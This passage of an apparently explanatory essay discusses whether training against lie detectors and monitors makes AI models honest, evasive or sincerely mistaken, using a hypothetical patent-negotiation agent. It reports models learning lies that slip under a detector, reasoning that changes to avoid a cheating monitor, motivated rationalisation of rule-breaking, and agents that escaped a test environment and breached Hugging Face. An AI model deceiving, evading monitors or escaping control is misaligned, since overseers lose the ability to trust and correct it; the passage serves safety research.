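The deceptive models were still distinguishable from honest ones, because many of their answers got higher lie scores than truthful answers did, though still below the cut-off used in training. A developer could have caught these answers with a lower cut-off, but with more false alarms. Cundy and Gleave recommend keeping a separate monitor out of the labelling, so that developers can use it to check whether a model has adapted to the detector used for labelling. They also recommend detectors that catch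 more than 90% of lies, training methods that involve less exploration, and a strong penalty for straying from an honest model.

Cundy and Gleave are unsure whether the honest results would hold for much larger models. Detectors tend to get more accurate as models grow, but larger models would also need fewer examples to learn which lies succeed. Developers of reasoning models also now tend to set β much lower than Cundy and Gleave did.

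### Why this doesn't test sincere error

In this experiment, a model could gain nothing by coming to believe its own lies. Cundy and Gleave used the detector only while labelling the dataset, and it read the activations of the original model, not those of the model in training. Two trained models that gave the same answer would receive the same score, even if only one of them believed it.

In the patent case, suppose the claimant's company pastes its negotiator's messages into an untouched copy of the model and reads the copy's activations. This wouldn't measure the negotiator's own belief that its chance is 60%. Training could therefore reward messages that look innocent in the copy's activations, but it couldn't reward the negotiator for being sincere.

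The falsehoods were also poorly suited to self-deception. Each question came with its own background facts, so the model had no single false claim to adopt across training. To sincerely believe a falsehood about the app, it would have had to misread a fault report it had been given. The claimant's agent, by contrast, would have the same proposition to believe in every round of negotiation, and its evidence would be ambiguous.

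The study shows that a detector can push models towards honesty or towards lies that get past it. It did not test whether a detector would also push them towards false belief. Testing that would require reading the activations of the model being trained, then checking whether the model used the falsehood in unrelated tasks, as Slocum and colleagues did with implanted facts.

Cundy and Gleave also describe work by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, in which a monitor read a model's reasoning during reinforcement learning and penalised plans to cheat. The reasoning changed so that it no longer set off the monitor. Unlike in Cundy and Gleave's experiment, the monitor read the model during training, but it read only what the model wrote, which a model can change without changing what it believes.

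### Changed justification or changed belief

Reinforcement learning can also lead models to rationalize breaking a rule. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025), researchers trained reasoning models towards objectives that conflicted with a "constitution", a set of written principles that the models received later. As the models disobeyed the constitution more, plausible-sounding excuses became more common in their reasoning. The models misinterpreted the principles or played down the harm in breaking them.

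People might recognise this as motivated reasoning, which could be either a changed belief or a changed justification. For example, the claimant's company might reward its agent for large settlements, then instruct it to give only honest estimates. The agent reasons that two unfavourable precedents arguably don't apply, and gives the defendant an estimate of 60%. If it then uses 40% to forecast royalty income, it has found an excuse for saying 60%. If it also sets aside the two precedents in the forecast, it has probably changed its mind.

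The constitution experiment looks more like a change in how the models justified their conduct. The training favoured the forbidden conduct before the models saw any rule against it, and the models then made more excuses as they disobeyed more. The researchers identified motivated reasoning from the models' written text, but that text can't establish that a model would misread the same principle when it had nothing to gain. A stronger test would be to ask the model to explain the principle to someone else, or to judge whether another system had broken it. A model that had only learned to excuse itself should still answer correctly.

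The boundary between the two may not be very firm, however. Smolin and Wilder found that a model's estimates depend partly on the reasoning it has just written. An agent that writes a one-sided argument for 60% may therefore raise its own estimate for the rest of the conversation, much as debaters were swayed by preparing one side. This would change the belief of only one copy of the agent, and the change would disappear when the conversation ended unless training reinforced it.

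An overseer who read such reasoning would find no admission of a lie. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* reports that a sufficiently powerful model with reasoning turned on could accurately recognise motivated reasoning in a smaller model. But it wasn't accurate in every set-up, and the researchers doubt that any existing model could recognise motivated reasoning in the most capable models.

Reading activations might help separate a conclusion from the arguments for it. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) applies probes for motivated reasoning before and after a model writes out its reasoning. If a probe could show that an agent had settled on 60% before it considered any precedents, the written argument would look like an after-the-fact justification. The agent might still believe 60%, just as people who make up their minds too early are often sincere.

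### Keeping monitors out of rewards

Developers partly control how much of this pressure their models face, because they decide whether a monitor's findings affect rewards. OpenAI has been fairly explicit about this since July 2026, when its agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, summarises the reinforcement learning guidelines that OpenAI published on 29 September. Under these guidelines, automated graders should penalise models that exploit their test environments, but should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training doesn't teach models to evade monitors that read it.

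This separation matters for sincere error too. A grader that sees only the claimant's messages and compares them with the evidence will penalise a claim of 60% whether or not the agent believes it, so accurate agents do best. If the grader can also read the agent's reasoning, it may penalise a bluffer who wrote 40% in its reasoning more harshly than a sincere believer. Hiding the reasoning removes that advantage for the believer, but not the advantage of a false belief that earns better settlements, since those rewards don't come from the grader.

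OpenAI also reads activations during training. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes classifiers that inspect a model's internal activity at every token it generates and pass possible problems to automated investigators. These look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to get around safeguards. The company aims to send an alert within 30 minutes. If staff can't show that a serious alert is false within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity.

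Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* also describes probes as the first layer of a system that alerts people. When OpenAI replayed its records of the Hugging Face incident through the new system, it issued an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

When a probe is used to alert people rather than to set rewards, the model's weights don't automatically move towards whatever the probe misses. Staff may still respond to an alert by changing the training or going back to an earlier version, which creates the slower pressure that Mowshowitz worried about. That pressure mainly affects dangerous actions, though. An overconfident estimate of a patent case, for example, would be unlikely to trigger an alert about data theft.

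A policy of keeping monitors out of rewards can also fail by accident. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that although it avoids penalising misaligned reasoning during reinforcement learning, graders had inadvertently scored the reasoning of some models, including released ones. In the announcement, which CommunityOne's *Accidental CoT Grading Analysis* reproduces, OpenAI says it fixed the problem and found no clear evidence of harm to monitorability, meaning how well a monitor can predict a model's behaviour from what the monitor can see. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis.

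Reinforcement learning might make a model's reasoning less revealing even if the training never grades that reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found no meaningful decline in monitorability at the scale of training then in use. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra after that study, in September 2026. According to TNW (2026), Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's when the model tried to evade oversight. OpenAI has not confirmed reports that it deliberately limited what could be seen of the model's outputs to improve its capabilities. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, blamed "confused reporting" for the alarm. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published that November, OpenAI says it evaluates monitorability during training and again before deployment.

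Outsiders have so far had to take most of this on trust. That may begin to change under agreements that OpenAI signed with four independent assessors on 16 November 2026. One of the four, Apollo Research, will put six people inside the company for four months, with access to selected training data, earlier versions of models and records of how staff intervened in training. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they will get less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

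Apollo will assess whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind such attempts. An agent that had learned to be sincerely overconfident might pass both checks, because it wouldn't be trying to subvert anything. But the same records could show whether its rewards had ever depended on a reading of its beliefs and, if so, whether its estimates then drifted away from the evidence.
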